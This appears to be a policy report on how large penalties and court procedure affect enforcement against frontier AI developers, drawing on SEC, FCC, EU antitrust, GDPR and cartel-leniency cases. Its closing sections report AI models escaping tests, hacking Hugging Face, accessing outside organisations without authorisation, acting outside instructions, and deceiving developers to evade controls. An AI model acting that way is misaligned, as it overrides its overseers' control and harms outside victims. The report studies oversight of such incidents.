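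In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* that George Jarkesy was entitled to a jury. The justices looked mainly at the purpose of the penalty. A jury is required when the money is meant to punish or deter, but not necessarily when it restores a victim's position. The SEC's penalties were meant to punish or deter, since the securities laws required the agency to consider culpability, deterrence and past violations, and did not require it to give the money to victims. The accusation also closely resembled fraud, which juries have traditionally decided.

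This test did not depend on the size of the penalty. Even a $5,000 penalty meant to deter fraud would require a jury, so a federal agency that already has to go before a jury faces no added jury requirement when Congress raises the maximum.

American criminal law ties procedure to the maximum penalty. In 2012 the Supreme Court considered a $6 million fine on Southern Union, a gas company that had stored mercury without a permit. The law allowed a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of the violation. The Court held that a jury, not the judge, had to find any fact that raised the maximum fine, such as the number of days.

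The SEC probably wins fewer cases without its in-house hearings. Those hearings allowed evidence that a federal court would exclude, and appeal judges had to accept the SEC's factual findings if the record adequately supported them. The law firm Bracewell (2024) notes that the SEC won more often in its own hearings than in federal court. The Wall Street Journal calculated in 2015 that the SEC had won against 90% of defendants in contested in-house hearings and 69% in court. If the choice of forum caused the whole gap, moving to court would cut the expected penalty by about 23%, and fines would have to be about 30% higher to make up for it. The law professor Urska Velikonja later found no robust link between the forum and the outcome, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

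### The AT&T and Verizon penalties

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, soon faced the same objection. Mobile carriers had sold customers' location data, and in 2018 journalists reported that a Missouri sheriff had obtained such data by uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The FCC proposed penalties in 2020 and confirmed them in 2024, at about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. Both companies paid, then challenged the orders, arguing that they should have had a jury. One federal appeals court agreed with AT&T, but another rejected Verizon's case.

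On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, reasoning that its penalty orders had never obliged anyone to pay. The FCC can't seize a carrier's assets, charge interest on an unpaid penalty or use the unpaid order against the carrier in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case again before a jury. If AT&T had refused to pay, the government could have waited until 2029 to sue over a programme that ended in 2019.

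The Congressional Research Service, in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues. The Justice Department may decline some cases because it has other priorities or too few lawyers. The president of the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group critical of agency power, told the Associated Press (2026) that the decision might encourage companies to fight orders in court before paying. But trials are expensive for companies, and few want a public dispute with their main regulator. In his dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas noted that when AT&T and Verizon paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in such a collection suit.

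The need to sue is a greater obstacle to collecting small penalties than large ones. If a trial costs the government $2 million, suing is easily worthwhile for a $50 million penalty but not for a $500,000 one, and a company that knows this can safely ignore an order to pay the smaller amount. Where an agency has to go to court whatever the size of the penalty, a higher maximum makes its threat to sue more believable.

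In *After FCC v. AT&T*, published in Notice & Comment, law graduate Ryan Keane doubts that the new trial would be a fresh start. The court would receive the agency's detailed findings and a specific dollar figure, and some appeals courts had barred carriers from disputing the agency's reading of the law. The Supreme Court's majority said carriers can now dispute both the facts and the law. If Keane is right about the influence of the agency's file, companies get less protection than the majority described, and the agency loses less by having to sue. In *Supreme Court Affirms Federal Agencies' Authority to Protect the Public*, the environmental law group Earthjustice welcomed the decision, and its lawyer Caroline Flynn called the two-stage system practical and fair.

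### The Excessive Fines Clause

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, so the amount of a penalty can make it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court first struck down a penalty under this clause in 1998. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in undeclared cash, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The money was lawfully his, and the sentencing guidelines put the maximum fine for the offence at $5,000. By five votes to four, the justices found the forfeiture "grossly disproportional" to the offence. In 2019 the Court confirmed that the clause also binds the states, so a frontier AI developer could use it to challenge a state penalty in California or New York.

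In 2005, California's Supreme Court set out the state's test for deciding whether a penalty is excessive, in a case about a $14.8 million penalty on the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds for giving away cigarettes. Judges compare the penalty with the company's culpability, the harm, the penalties in similar laws and the company's ability to pay. Considering ability to pay helps the state when the defendant is as large as Alphabet.

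A high statutory maximum can make a fine easier to defend, because judges treat it as evidence of how seriously the legislature took the offence. Some federal appeals courts presume that a penalty within the statutory range is constitutional. In 2021 one of them upheld penalties of about $1.18 million against a medical practice that had submitted 214 false claims and overcharged the government by $755.54. The law set a minimum penalty of $5,500 per claim. California's SB 53 also sets its maximum per violation, so a court could approve a large total for many small breaches.

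### European fines as criminal penalties

European human rights law gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right to an independent court. Governments could avoid this by calling their fines administrative, so the European Court of Human Rights applies its own definition of a criminal charge, which it set out in *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976). The judges consider how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe a penalty the accused risks.

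The Strasbourg court assesses severity by looking at the maximum penalty as well as the one actually imposed. But the threshold for treating a penalty as criminal is low. In 1984 the court treated a German traffic fine of 60 marks as criminal because the rule applied to all road users and was meant to deter and punish. Ceilings of 1% and 3% of turnover are both far above any threshold the *Engel* test could set.

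The leading case on company fines concerns Menarini, an Italian company that sold diabetes tests. In 2003 Italy's competition authority fined it €6 million for fixing prices and sharing markets with competitors, under a law with a ceiling of 10% of turnover. The European Court of Human Rights (2011) found that the fine was a criminal penalty. It also found, by six votes to one, that an administrative authority could impose the fine because the company could challenge it before courts with "full jurisdiction". Those courts had examined the facts, the law and the authority's technical findings, and could have changed the amount of the fine.

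Menarini received a less thorough review than this may suggest. *Affaire A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011) records that the first Italian court described its own review as "weak". That court could check whether the authority's reasoning was logical and consistent, but could not substitute its own technical opinion. The Strasbourg judges were satisfied by the fuller review that Italy's highest administrative court carried out.

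EU legislation states that the Commission's competition fines are not criminal. But it also lets the EU courts cancel, reduce or increase them, as Sharpston (2011) explained in *KME Germany & Ors v Commission*, her advice to the Court of Justice on a copper tube cartel. In December 2011, the Court ruled in that case that judges must examine the facts and the law in depth and cannot use the Commission's discretion as a reason not to. Two years later, in a case about the lift manufacturer Schindler, it adopted essentially the same reasoning as in *Menarini*, according to an article published by PYMNTS.

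A developer could argue that a fine of several billion euros needs stronger safeguards than these. The European Court of Human Rights allows weaker safeguards for penalties outside the "hard core" of criminal law, and a fine that large might fall inside it. The argument has had little success so far. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.42 billion fine that the Commission had imposed on Google under the same system.

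### Proportionate fines

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires penalties to be proportionate to the offence. This can limit fines based on turnover. In 2019 Germany's federal data protection commissioner fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because its call centre identified customers by name and date of birth alone. The regional court in Bonn agreed that this broke the law but cut the fine to €900,000. It objected that basing the calculation mainly on turnover produces excessive fines for minor breaches by large companies.

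By the same reasoning, the Commission could not defend fining Alphabet close to 3% of its turnover for a late document. But proportionality can justify a very large fine when the breach is serious.

### What EU courts do to large fines

The General Court hears challenges to Commission fines first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Cartel Law* blog counted the outcomes of cartel cases in both courts. The table shows the General Court's judgments.

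| Outcome in the General Court | 1995–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision annulled in full | 14 (6%) | 9 (16%) |
| Decision partly annulled or fine reduced | 127 (56%) | 15 (27%) |
| Challenge dismissed | 85 (38%) | 32 (57%) |
| Average duration | 40 months | 53 months |

Companies at least partly won 62% of the earlier cases and 43% of the later ones. The Commission's fines rose over these years, so if the court had become stricter with the Commission as fines grew, companies would have won more often. Full annulments became more common, but there were only nine, and the Commission readopted all nine decisions with fines.

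Cases in the General Court took longer in the later period, while the average appeal to the Court of Justice shortened from 35 months to 24. A company that used both courts could expect to wait more than six years in either period.

Readopting a decision can take far longer. In 2002, the Commission first fined a group of steelmakers for a cartel in reinforcing bars. EU courts annulled that decision in 2007 and its replacement in 2017, both times because of legal or procedural errors. The Commission issued a third decision in 2019, and in 2024 the Court of Justice upheld it for one steelmaker and annulled part of it for another.

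A more recent count, *Mapping Reversals* (Schrepel and Parrish, 2025), covers 241 Court of Justice judgments from 2014 to 2024, when Margrethe Vestager was competition commissioner. It found that the Commission lost 24.6% of its antitrust decisions. But many of the 241 cases concerned state aid (government support for companies), where the Commission orders repayment and imposes no fine.

Schrepel and Parrish also report that the Court overturned only one decision on abuse of dominance, the one against Intel, and none that began under Vestager. This finding makes the Commission's record look better than it was, because the study leaves out cases that ended in the General Court or had not yet gone beyond it. The table shows the General Court's results for all six fines for abuse of dominance that the Commission imposed on Intel, Google and Qualcomm between 2009 and 2019.

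| Decision | Original fine | Result in the General Court |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, rebates (2009) | €1.06bn | annulled, later replaced by €237m |
| Google, shopping search (2017) | €2.42bn | upheld |
| Qualcomm, payments to Apple (2018) | €997m | annulled |
| Google, Android (2018) | €4.34bn | reduced to €4.13bn |
| Google, search advertising (2019) | €1.49bn | annulled |
| Qualcomm, below-cost sales (2019) | €242m | reduced to €239m |

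The General Court annulled half of the decisions but left about two thirds of the total fines in place, roughly €7 billion of €10.5 billion. If companies had foreseen these results, the Commission would have needed to set fines about 50% higher to keep the same deterrent effect. That increase is small compared with the gap between most fines and their maximums.

The Intel and Qualcomm cases failed mainly because of flaws in the Commission's work. The General Court found errors in the Commission's attempt to show that an equally efficient rival could not have matched Intel's rebates, and the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in October 2024. In Qualcomm's case, the Commission had not properly recorded interviews with outside companies, so Qualcomm could not check whether the interviews contained evidence in its favour. The General Court also found that the Commission had ignored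 the fact that Apple had no technical alternative to Qualcomm's chips for most of its needs. The Commission did not appeal.

After winning its case, Intel claimed €593 million in interest for the years the Commission had held its payment. The risk of owing that much interest gives a regulator another reason to prepare a large case slowly.

### Whether review improves decisions

One argument for strict procedure is that a regulator should be slow to fine a company a billion euros, and that judges catch mistakes. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, catching mistakes can also strengthen deterrence, because a firm has less reason to obey the law if it may be fined even when it complies.

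There is some evidence that court review makes regulators more careful. In 2002 the General Court annulled three of the Commission's merger prohibitions within five months, criticising its economic analysis. The Commission responded by appointing a chief competition economist and having separate teams of officials test its cases before a decision. The rise in the share of cartel challenges that were dismissed, from 38% to 57%, may also reflect better decisions, although the courts may just have settled the main legal questions by then.

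Qualcomm's case is harder to defend as a correction. The General Court's criticism of the interviews did not show that the company was innocent, and a better record might have supported the same fine. The Commission let the case end there, so a possible violation went unpunished because of a mistake in record-keeping. The AI Office could make similar mistakes in its first cases, because it has no earlier judgments on frontier models and will probably rely on interviews with a developer's employees and outside testers.

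Slow court review does less harm in the EU because an appeal does not normally suspend the Commission's decision, so a developer would have to correct a safety failure while the courts considered the fine.

### AI enforcers that act alone and those that need a court

In the AI laws, higher maximum penalties do not come with stricter procedure. The Commission can itself fine Alphabet more than €9 billion, while California's Attorney General must win in court to collect even $1 million.

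The safeguards on the AI Office's fines come mostly after the decision, when judges can examine the evidence and change the fine. The Office's lawyers and engineers must be able to explain to a court why a test result showed a systemic risk and why the developer should have acted. They would still need to do this under a 1% ceiling, though developers would have less reason to challenge smaller fines in court.

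National authorities enforce most of the EU's other AI rules, and the Act allows countries to have their courts impose the fines. Denmark does this in data protection, where the regulator proposes a fine and a court decides. In one early case, the regulator recommended a fine of 1.5 million kroner for a furniture company, and the court imposed 100,000.

California's SB 53 combines a demanding procedure with a low maximum penalty. The Attorney General has to prepare a full lawsuit to recover at most $1 million for a late incident report, so such a case may never be worth bringing on its own. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, and in 2020 California's Supreme Court held that judges, not juries, decide the state's civil penalty suits under its unfair competition law. If courts treat SB 53 the same way, a developer would have no right to a jury.

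New York's Attorney General also must sue to penalize safety breaches. But the new state office can impose its daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement without going to court, because *Jarkesy* applies only to federal penalties.

South Korea's ministry can impose its fine without going to court, but under the country's general law on administrative fines, a company's objection cancels the fine and sends the matter to a judge. Because the maximum is 30 million won, few developers would find it worthwhile to object, except to protect their reputation.

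If Congress created a federal AI regulator, the procedure for imposing penalties would probably depend on the type of breach. A false statement about a model's safety resembles fraud, so after *Jarkesy* the developer could demand a jury. A missing risk assessment is closer to a breach of workplace safety rules, and in 1977 the Supreme Court allowed an agency to penalize those breaches without a jury. The Court distinguished that decision in *Jarkesy* but did not overrule it. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by copying the FCC's system, in which the agency investigates and proposes a penalty but the government must win a jury trial to collect it. Congress could also let the agency bring those suits itself instead of relying on the Justice Department.

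## What large penalties do to reporting and concealment

A regulator can penalize only the violations it learns about, and it learns about many of them from a firm's own records. If the firm never ran a test, or deleted the result, even a good investigator may find nothing. Firms can therefore lower their chance of being penalized, and a larger penalty gives them more reason to do so.

This matters more for AI than for most industries. A mine inspector can see an unsafe roof, but an AI Office official can't see how a model behaved in an internal test unless the developer recorded the result and hands it over.

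### Spending to avoid detection

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, considers offenders who can spend money to reduce their chance of being fined. A higher fine makes that spending more worthwhile. Because this spending benefits nobody else, the best fine may be lower than the highest possible one.

Suppose a firm that breaks a rule has a 20% chance of being fined, and spending €3 million on concealment cuts that chance to 1%. The table shows what the violation costs the firm on average.

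| | Fine of €10m | Fine of €50m |
|---|---|---|
| Without concealment | €2m | €10m |
| With concealment | €3.1m | €3.5m |
| Cheaper choice | no concealment | concealment |

When the fine rises to €50 million, the firm starts to hide the violation. Its expected penalty falls from €2 million to €0.5 million, but concealment costs it €3 million, so the violation now costs €3.5 million in total instead of €2 million. The break-even test counts only the expected penalty, so it wrongly shows weaker deterrence. If a firm bears the cost of hiding its violations, concealment can cancel much of the extra deterrence from a higher fine, but it can't make the higher fine deter less than the lower one.

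The regulator still loses information. In this example, it used to find one violation in five and now finds one in a hundred. One of the missed violations could involve a dangerous AI model that the regulator would have restricted.

Large penalties may also lead law-abiding firms to spend too much on avoiding them. Kobayashi warned in *Antitrust, Agency and Amnesty* (2002) that record American price-fixing fines could have this effect, partly because a company is liable for what its employees do. Customers would then pay higher prices, which is the harm antitrust law exists to prevent. He thought the Justice Department's wider use of leniency made the problem worse.

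His warning depends on fines being higher than they should be. *American Cartel Enforcement in Our Global Era* (2017), from the advocacy group the American Antitrust Institute, argued that price-fixing penalties were too low and proposed a maximum of $1 billion for companies. The question of whether fines are too high also arises for AI developers, although some of their extra spending would pay for safety tests that benefit the public.

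### Firms that investigate themselves

Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for its own violations, as the law professor Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), by Arlen and Kraakman, gives an example. If a firm doesn't monitor its employees, they commit five violations and the government has a 20% chance of detecting each, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm does monitor them, they commit only three violations, but the government has a 50% chance of detecting each because it can obtain what the firm has found. The firm then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring.

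Monitoring adds $500,000 to this firm's expected fines if the fine is $1 million and $50 million if the fine is $100 million, so no increase in the fine can lead the firm to monitor.

With other numbers, a larger fine instead encourages monitoring. Suppose monitoring reduces the violations to two and raises the probability of detection only to one in three. The firm then expects to pay two thirds of a fine instead of a whole one, which saves it about $33 million if the fine is $100 million but only about $333,000 if the fine is $1 million. Whether a high penalty promotes or discourages self-investigation depends on whether monitoring prevents enough violations to offset the higher chance that the rest are detected.

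The argument assumes that the government has a reasonable chance of getting the firm's records. Arlen and Kraakman point out that prosecutors can subpoena them. In one case, prosecutors obtained evidence against the securities firm Princeton Newport from its own documents and taped phone calls.

Arlen and Kraakman suggest penalizing firms for failing to monitor. In their example, a firm that monitors properly owes nothing, while one that doesn't expects to pay twice what monitoring would have cost. This approach works only if courts can recognise proper monitoring. The system they recommend most widely therefore keeps a high penalty for every violation and reduces it for firms that monitor, investigate and report. They worry about self-investigation but don't recommend low penalties.

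SB 53 and the EU AI Act already resemble this duty-based approach. A developer breaks them by not carrying out or documenting the required assessment, or by not acting on a risk. Discovering that its model could help someone build a weapon is not itself a violation.

The discovery can still be expensive, because the developer may have to delay the release. If it ignores the test result instead, that is good evidence of the intent or negligence the Commission must prove before it can impose a fine. A developer that fears a fine of billions might therefore choose tests that are unlikely to find anything, and argue that those tests satisfy a vague duty. Under SB 53, developers are tempted to write vague safety frameworks, because California can penalize a large developer for departing from its own framework. That temptation is fairly weak, because the maximum penalty is $1 million.

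### Lower penalties for firms that report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, offer a reply to these worries. If the law penalizes offenders less when they report themselves, the government saves the cost of finding them, and the offenders face a certain smaller penalty instead of an uncertain larger one.

A firm with a 10% chance of a €100 million fine has an expected penalty of €10 million. If the government charges €9.5 million to firms that report their own violations, a firm that has broken the rule does better by reporting. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much, so deterrence hardly changes.

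The fine for hiding a violation limits how much the government can fine a firm that reports one. If the fine for hiding were €1 million, with the same 10% chance of detection, firms would go back to hiding violations once the fine for firms that report exceeded €100,000. A high maximum lets the government impose a substantial fine on firms that report and still give them a good reason to report.

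Reporting a violation may also lead to lawsuits, lost customers or an order to withdraw a product, and a lower fine doesn't prevent any of these. A lower fine also doesn't help if the firm has avoided looking for violations and so has nothing to report.

### Cartel leniency in the United States

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has offered leniency to companies that report their own cartels since 1978. Only 17 companies applied in the first 15 years, and ten of them qualified, according to *Recent Enhancements in Antitrust Criminal Enforcement* (Harrison and Bell, 2006). In 1993 the division made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel the division did not know about, if the company met certain conditions. It also made leniency possible after an investigation had begun. Between 1998 and 2002, companies and individuals submitted an average of about 11 applications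 a year.

The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the U.S. Justice Department's 1993 leniency reform raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and cut the formation rate by 59%. Nobody can count secret cartels, so he inferred these figures from how the number of prosecutions changed over time. If leniency works, discoveries should jump at first and then fall below their old level as fewer cartels form, and the number of cases rose and fell this way. But the department also began to seek much larger fines in the mid-1990s, so leniency may not explain the whole change.

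The 2004 law that raised the maximum corporate fine tenfold, to $100 million, and the maximum prison term to ten years also removed a major cost of reporting. Previously, a company that confessed still faced treble damages for the whole cartel. Now a leniency applicant that helps the victims with their lawsuits owes only the actual damage from its own conduct.

The table, from GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), compares leniency applications in the six years before and after the change.

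| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 78 | 81 |
| Successful applications | 54 | 56 |
| About cartels unknown to the division | 17 | 33 |
| About cartels it already knew of | 23 | 13 |
| From companies under investigation over another cartel | 14 | 10 |

The last three rows break down the successful applications. The total barely changed, but companies reported almost twice as many cartels the division had known nothing about. Division officials consider those reports the most valuable.

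The GAO could not say whether the law caused the increase. More countries had adopted leniency programmes in those years, which gave international cartels other reasons to confess. Applications had also jumped to 25 in 2003, before the law passed. In 2005, the first full year under the new law, 19 of the 25 applications failed, mostly because companies had rushed to report conduct that was not criminal.

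GAO also interviewed defence lawyers who had handled 18 leniency applications, 14 of them from before the law. The lawyers said their clients had cared most about prison and corporate fines, and less about relief from damages. This supports the idea that severe penalties encourage reporting, although those penalties included prison, which the AI laws don't.

The 2004 increase is a weak test of a higher maximum fine, because it probably did not change expected fines much. It applied only to later offences, and prosecutors were already obtaining fines above the old maximum under the rule that allows fines of up to twice the gain or loss. Harrison and Bell cite a $500 million fine on the vitamin maker Hoffmann-La Roche as an example.

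Laboratory evidence more clearly supports combining a high fine with leniency. In an experiment published in 2015, the economist Maria Bigoni and three colleagues found that a high fine strongly deterred participants from forming cartels when the first to report received immunity, even if the authority had no chance of detecting the cartel by itself. Participants feared that their partners would report first.

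A developer that hides a safety failure usually has no partner in the concealment who might report it. Its own employees are the most likely to expose the failure, but they face no fine and so gain nothing from leniency for the company.

### Data breach reports under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, an organisation must generally tell its regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The ICO received about 13,800 reports in the year to March 2019, up from about 3,300 the year before, according to its annual report. The GDPR's much higher maximum fine evidently did not stop organisations in general from reporting breaches.

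The higher maximum and the duty to report took effect on the same day, so the increase does not show that the higher maximum encouraged reporting. Organisations also had little to fear, since fewer than 0.5% of the reports the ICO dealt with that year led to a fine or a formal improvement plan. Nobody knows how many breaches went unreported.

The GDPR also punishes failure to report less severely than Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning implies it should. The maximum fine for failing to report a breach is 2% of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. Poor security can violate one of the law's basic principles, for which the maximum is twice as high.

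British Airways and Marriott had both reported their breaches to the ICO. If a company that stays silent loses only a discount like Marriott's 20%, reporting pays only if the regulator has at least an 80% chance of finding out anyway. The chance may often be that high for a data breach, because criminals sell or publish what they steal.

Authorities can punish concealment separately from the underlying failure, as they did with Uber. Hackers stole the data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016. The company paid them $100,000 and told neither the victims nor regulators for a year, until a new chief executive disclosed the breach. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the American states. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.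 Managers decide whether to report, and the threat of personal punishment probably concerns them more than a corporate fine.

### Incident reports from AI developers

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for future policy. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks what they say. A penalty that discouraged developers from producing evidence would undermine this purpose.

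SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
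- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York gives developers 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

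The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

Neither law sets a higher maximum for hiding an incident than for the safety failure behind it.

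Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and that staying silent would bring the same costs, plus a penalty, if the incident came out later. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of it coming out, the penalty has to exceed $20 million before reporting is cheaper. If the chance is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $80 million. California's $1 million penalty is enough only if the chance is above 95%. Many developers will report because the law requires it, but the penalty gives the others little reason to.

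The European maximum is easily high enough for a company like Alphabet. But if the Commission fined reported failures as heavily as hidden ones, a developer would gain little by reporting them. The Act allows the Commission to impose lower fines for reported failures but doesn't require it to.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a serious hack that hurts nobody can fall outside it. A higher maximum penalty would have made no difference, because a developer can't be penalized for failing to file a report the law doesn't require.

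The European definition is broader in some respects. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of this incident but may not cover future ones.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A developer that discloses an incident voluntarily may lose customers to a rival that keeps quiet, so it has some reason to want a reporting duty that applies to both. The following month Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write recommendations on wider incident reporting, independent verification and auditors inside the companies (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

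California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about its models' security and risks, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By then the company had revealed more cases of its agents acting outside their instructions. An investigation can obtain evidence that the reporting duty misses, but the state needs to know that something has happened before it can open one. The attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim, but if a model deceives its developer on the developer's own servers, perhaps only a few employees will know.

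### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bans large and small frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The ban covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide them with an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the protected group. An engineer outside the safety team who notices that someone has altered a test result may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report suspected legal violations, but much dangerous conduct by a developer may be legal.

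The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office also has a channel for anonymous reports.

All 16 antitrust specialists who gave the GAO an opinion on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation supported it, and Congress banned retaliation against cartel whistleblowers in 2020. But of the 21 specialists the GAO interviewed, nine thought that paying whistleblowers could uncover and deter more cartels, while 11 said it could hinder enforcement.

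Governments usually pay whistleblower rewards as a share of the penalty, so larger penalties can bring larger rewards. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. None of the four AI laws offers rewards. Under the SEC's rule, a single SB 53 violation could never earn one, while a €100 million fine under Article 101 would bring €10 million to €30 million. A reward that large might persuade an employee to give up a career in the industry, but it would also give the developer's lawyers an obvious way to attack the employee's credibility in court.

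## Designing penalties for frontier AI developers

Most of the evidence on large penalties comes from cases involving cartels, banks, mines and data breaches. Frontier AI developers differ from the firms in those cases in ways that do not all support the same kind of maximum penalty.

### How far the older evidence applies

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers. A regulator can watch five companies closely, which weakens Becker's argument for enormous fines, because that argument rests on the cost of catching offenders. If close supervision raises the chance of a sanction from 10% to 50%, the fine needed to deter violations falls from ten times the expected harm to twice, which favours a lower ceiling. But five companies could hardly overwhelm a tribunal with cases as American mine operators did after 2007, so one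 practical objection to a higher ceiling is also weaker.

The worst harms are rare and could exceed what any developer owns, but several developers could pay a fine based on the expected harm from skipping a safeguard. Suppose that skipping a safeguard adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an accident costing €1 trillion, so the expected harm is €100 million. If the regulator penalizes one skipped safeguard in four, the fine should be €400 million, so that the average penalty per skipped safeguard equals the expected harm. This favours a ceiling hundreds of times higher than California's. The EU's ceiling of 3% of revenue exceeds €400 million for any developer with revenue above about €13 billion.

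The standards are also new and technical, so competent engineers can disagree about whether a test was adequate, which makes Andreoni's problem of cautious judges worse. This favours a lower maximum penalty for duties such as assessing systemic risk, at least until courts have explained what those duties require. It does not justify a low maximum for ignoring a deadline or lying about whether a test took place.

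Investors value the leading developers far above their current sales. In June 2026 Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported on OpenAI's plan to list its shares. If the company's annual revenue were $30 billion, an illustrative figure, a 3% fine would be $900 million, less than a tenth of 1% of a trillion-dollar valuation. Releasing a model before a rival does could easily be worth more. Growth further shrinks the maximum fine relative to current revenue, because Article 101 uses the preceding year's turnover. If a developer's revenue triples in a year, the 3% ceiling is only 1% of its current revenue. High valuations and rapid growth both favour a higher percentage or a different base.

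The speed of AI development is a better argument for orders that take effect immediately than for larger fines. Appeals against EU cartel fines took about four years on average, and a developer may replace its main model several times in that period. If its managers discount future costs by 15% a year, a fine due in four years matters to them 57% as much as the same fine due today. A ceiling about 1.75 times as high could make up for that, but it would do nothing about the model while people are using it.

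### The AI Office's first four months

By early December 2026 the AI Office had announced no fines and had used only the mildest of its formal powers. As Christoph describes, the AI Act orders these powers by severity. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself and request its source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the matter. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give access and how the Commission chooses outside experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing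 Act*).

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Because the Office has so few inspectors, these channels may help it learn of violations more than the requests do.

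OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations then gave the Office specific incidents to investigate. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests to the most advanced developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents.

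It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape during testing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption covers both cases. If the courts agree, the developers will not be fined for the escapes, however high the maximum penalty. They could still be fined for giving misleading answers, if the request for information was lawful.

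Compulsory powers already seem to matter more than the size of the fine behind them. The Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Since August, a developer that stalled in the same way would risk a fine for the refusal alone.

The Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports 145 staff, with 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If all 72 worked on the five leading developers, about 14 officials would cover each one. The UK's data protection regulator is several times larger and still issues few fines, so more staff alone would not guarantee enforcement. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report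 by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

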